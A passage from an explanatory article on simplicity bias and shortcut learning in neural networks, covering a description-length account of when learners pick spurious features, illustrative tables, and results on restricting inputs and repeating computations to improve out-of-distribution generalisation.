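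Photos of birds are a common example. Water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a network can classify most photos by their background, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the two-part code to work out when a learner makes this mistake. A simple but less accurate rule takes few bits to describe but many bits per label, so it has the shortest total description when there are few examples. As the data grow, the bits per label matter more, and the learner switches to longer, more accurate rules.

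Suppose the task is to classify digits that are coloured and have small watermarks. The colour is a rough guide to the label, the shape is what really determines it, and the watermarks, once memorised, predict the training labels even better than the shape does. With made-up numbers:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Accuracy in training | Bits per label | Has the shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
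| Colour | 100 | 90% | 0.469 | up to about 2,600 examples |
| Shape | 1,100 | 99% | 0.081 | from 2,600 to about 288,000 |
| Watermarks | 21,100 | 99.9% | 0.011 | above 288,000 |

With fewer than 2,600 examples, a learner that prefers short descriptions chooses the misleading colour. Between 2,600 and 288,000, the same preference keeps it from relying on the misleading watermarks. Multiplying the bits for the rule by five, as a stronger penalty would, raises both limits fivefold, to about 13,000 and 1.4 million. With 5,000 examples, the stronger penalty therefore makes the learner choose colour instead of shape, but with 500,000 it keeps the learner from relying on the watermarks. If colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, a learner that follows the two-part code would never choose shape, however much data it had.

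Marty and colleagues tested this by training real networks to tell whether such digits were below or above 5. They estimated the description length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it when only that rule's feature predicted the label. Then they trained networks on different amounts of data and checked which feature each network relied on. The training-set sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although real networks switch gradually. The features in this test were separate and easy to control, which may not be true of features in real photos.

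A feature can also be simple in more than one sense. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists definitions based on the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes, and the feature's size and position in an image. Parameter counts come closest to the first definition. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks learned to classify images made of a handwritten digit next to a CIFAR-10 photo. An ordinary ReLU network relied only on the digit, and its accuracy on the photos was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Replacing the ReLU with other functions could steer the network towards either the digit or the photo, so which feature is simpler depends partly on the network.

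### Limiting the inputs by design

Another way to avoid a shortcut is to withhold the misleading inputs from the network. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a small transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. In one, the network read everything written so far, including the working for other parts of the problem, while in the other it read only the part it was solving. Answers were single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

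| Length of the working, relative to the longest in training | Reads everything (%) | Reads only the current part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Yang and colleagues prove that a network that reads the whole text can represent the correct rule with only a constant factor more parameters. But it can also represent shortcuts, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the text that happens to match the answer in training. If a shortcut has a shorter description than the shortest rule that uses only the current part, it must get some part wrong when that part appears alone. Otherwise, applying the shortcut to the current part alone would give a shorter rule that uses only that part. A penalty on description length would favour such a shortcut.

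This restriction is a strong form of feature sparsity, but it works because the designers knew which inputs matter. With an L0 or L1 penalty, the model has to learn which inputs matter from the training data, where the shortcut and the right rule may look the same.

Repeating the same computation can also narrow the choice of rules. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a puzzle about cycles. Take a version with three points, where the true rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, and the training data contain only the first two facts. A network that can represent any function might send 2 anywhere. Now suppose the network must produce each answer by applying one function four times in a row. Four steps are enough to bring every point onto a loop, so the answers 1 and 2 both lie on loops. They share the same loop, because repeated steps lead from 1 to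 2. If that loop had only two points, four steps would return 1 to itself, so it must contain all three points, and the network must send 2 to 0.

- If 2 went to itself, 1 and 2 would both end at 2, but two different points on loops never merge.
- If 2 went to 1, then 1 and 2 would swap places. They would have to be on a loop of two, and four steps around a loop of two lead back to the start.

Only the true answer, 0, is left. This required no penalty on the size or number of weights, although not every number of repetitions works. For transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on new data from the training source stopped improving after a few repetitions, while out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising with more. As with the Californian validation set, the in-distribution test did not show this improvement.
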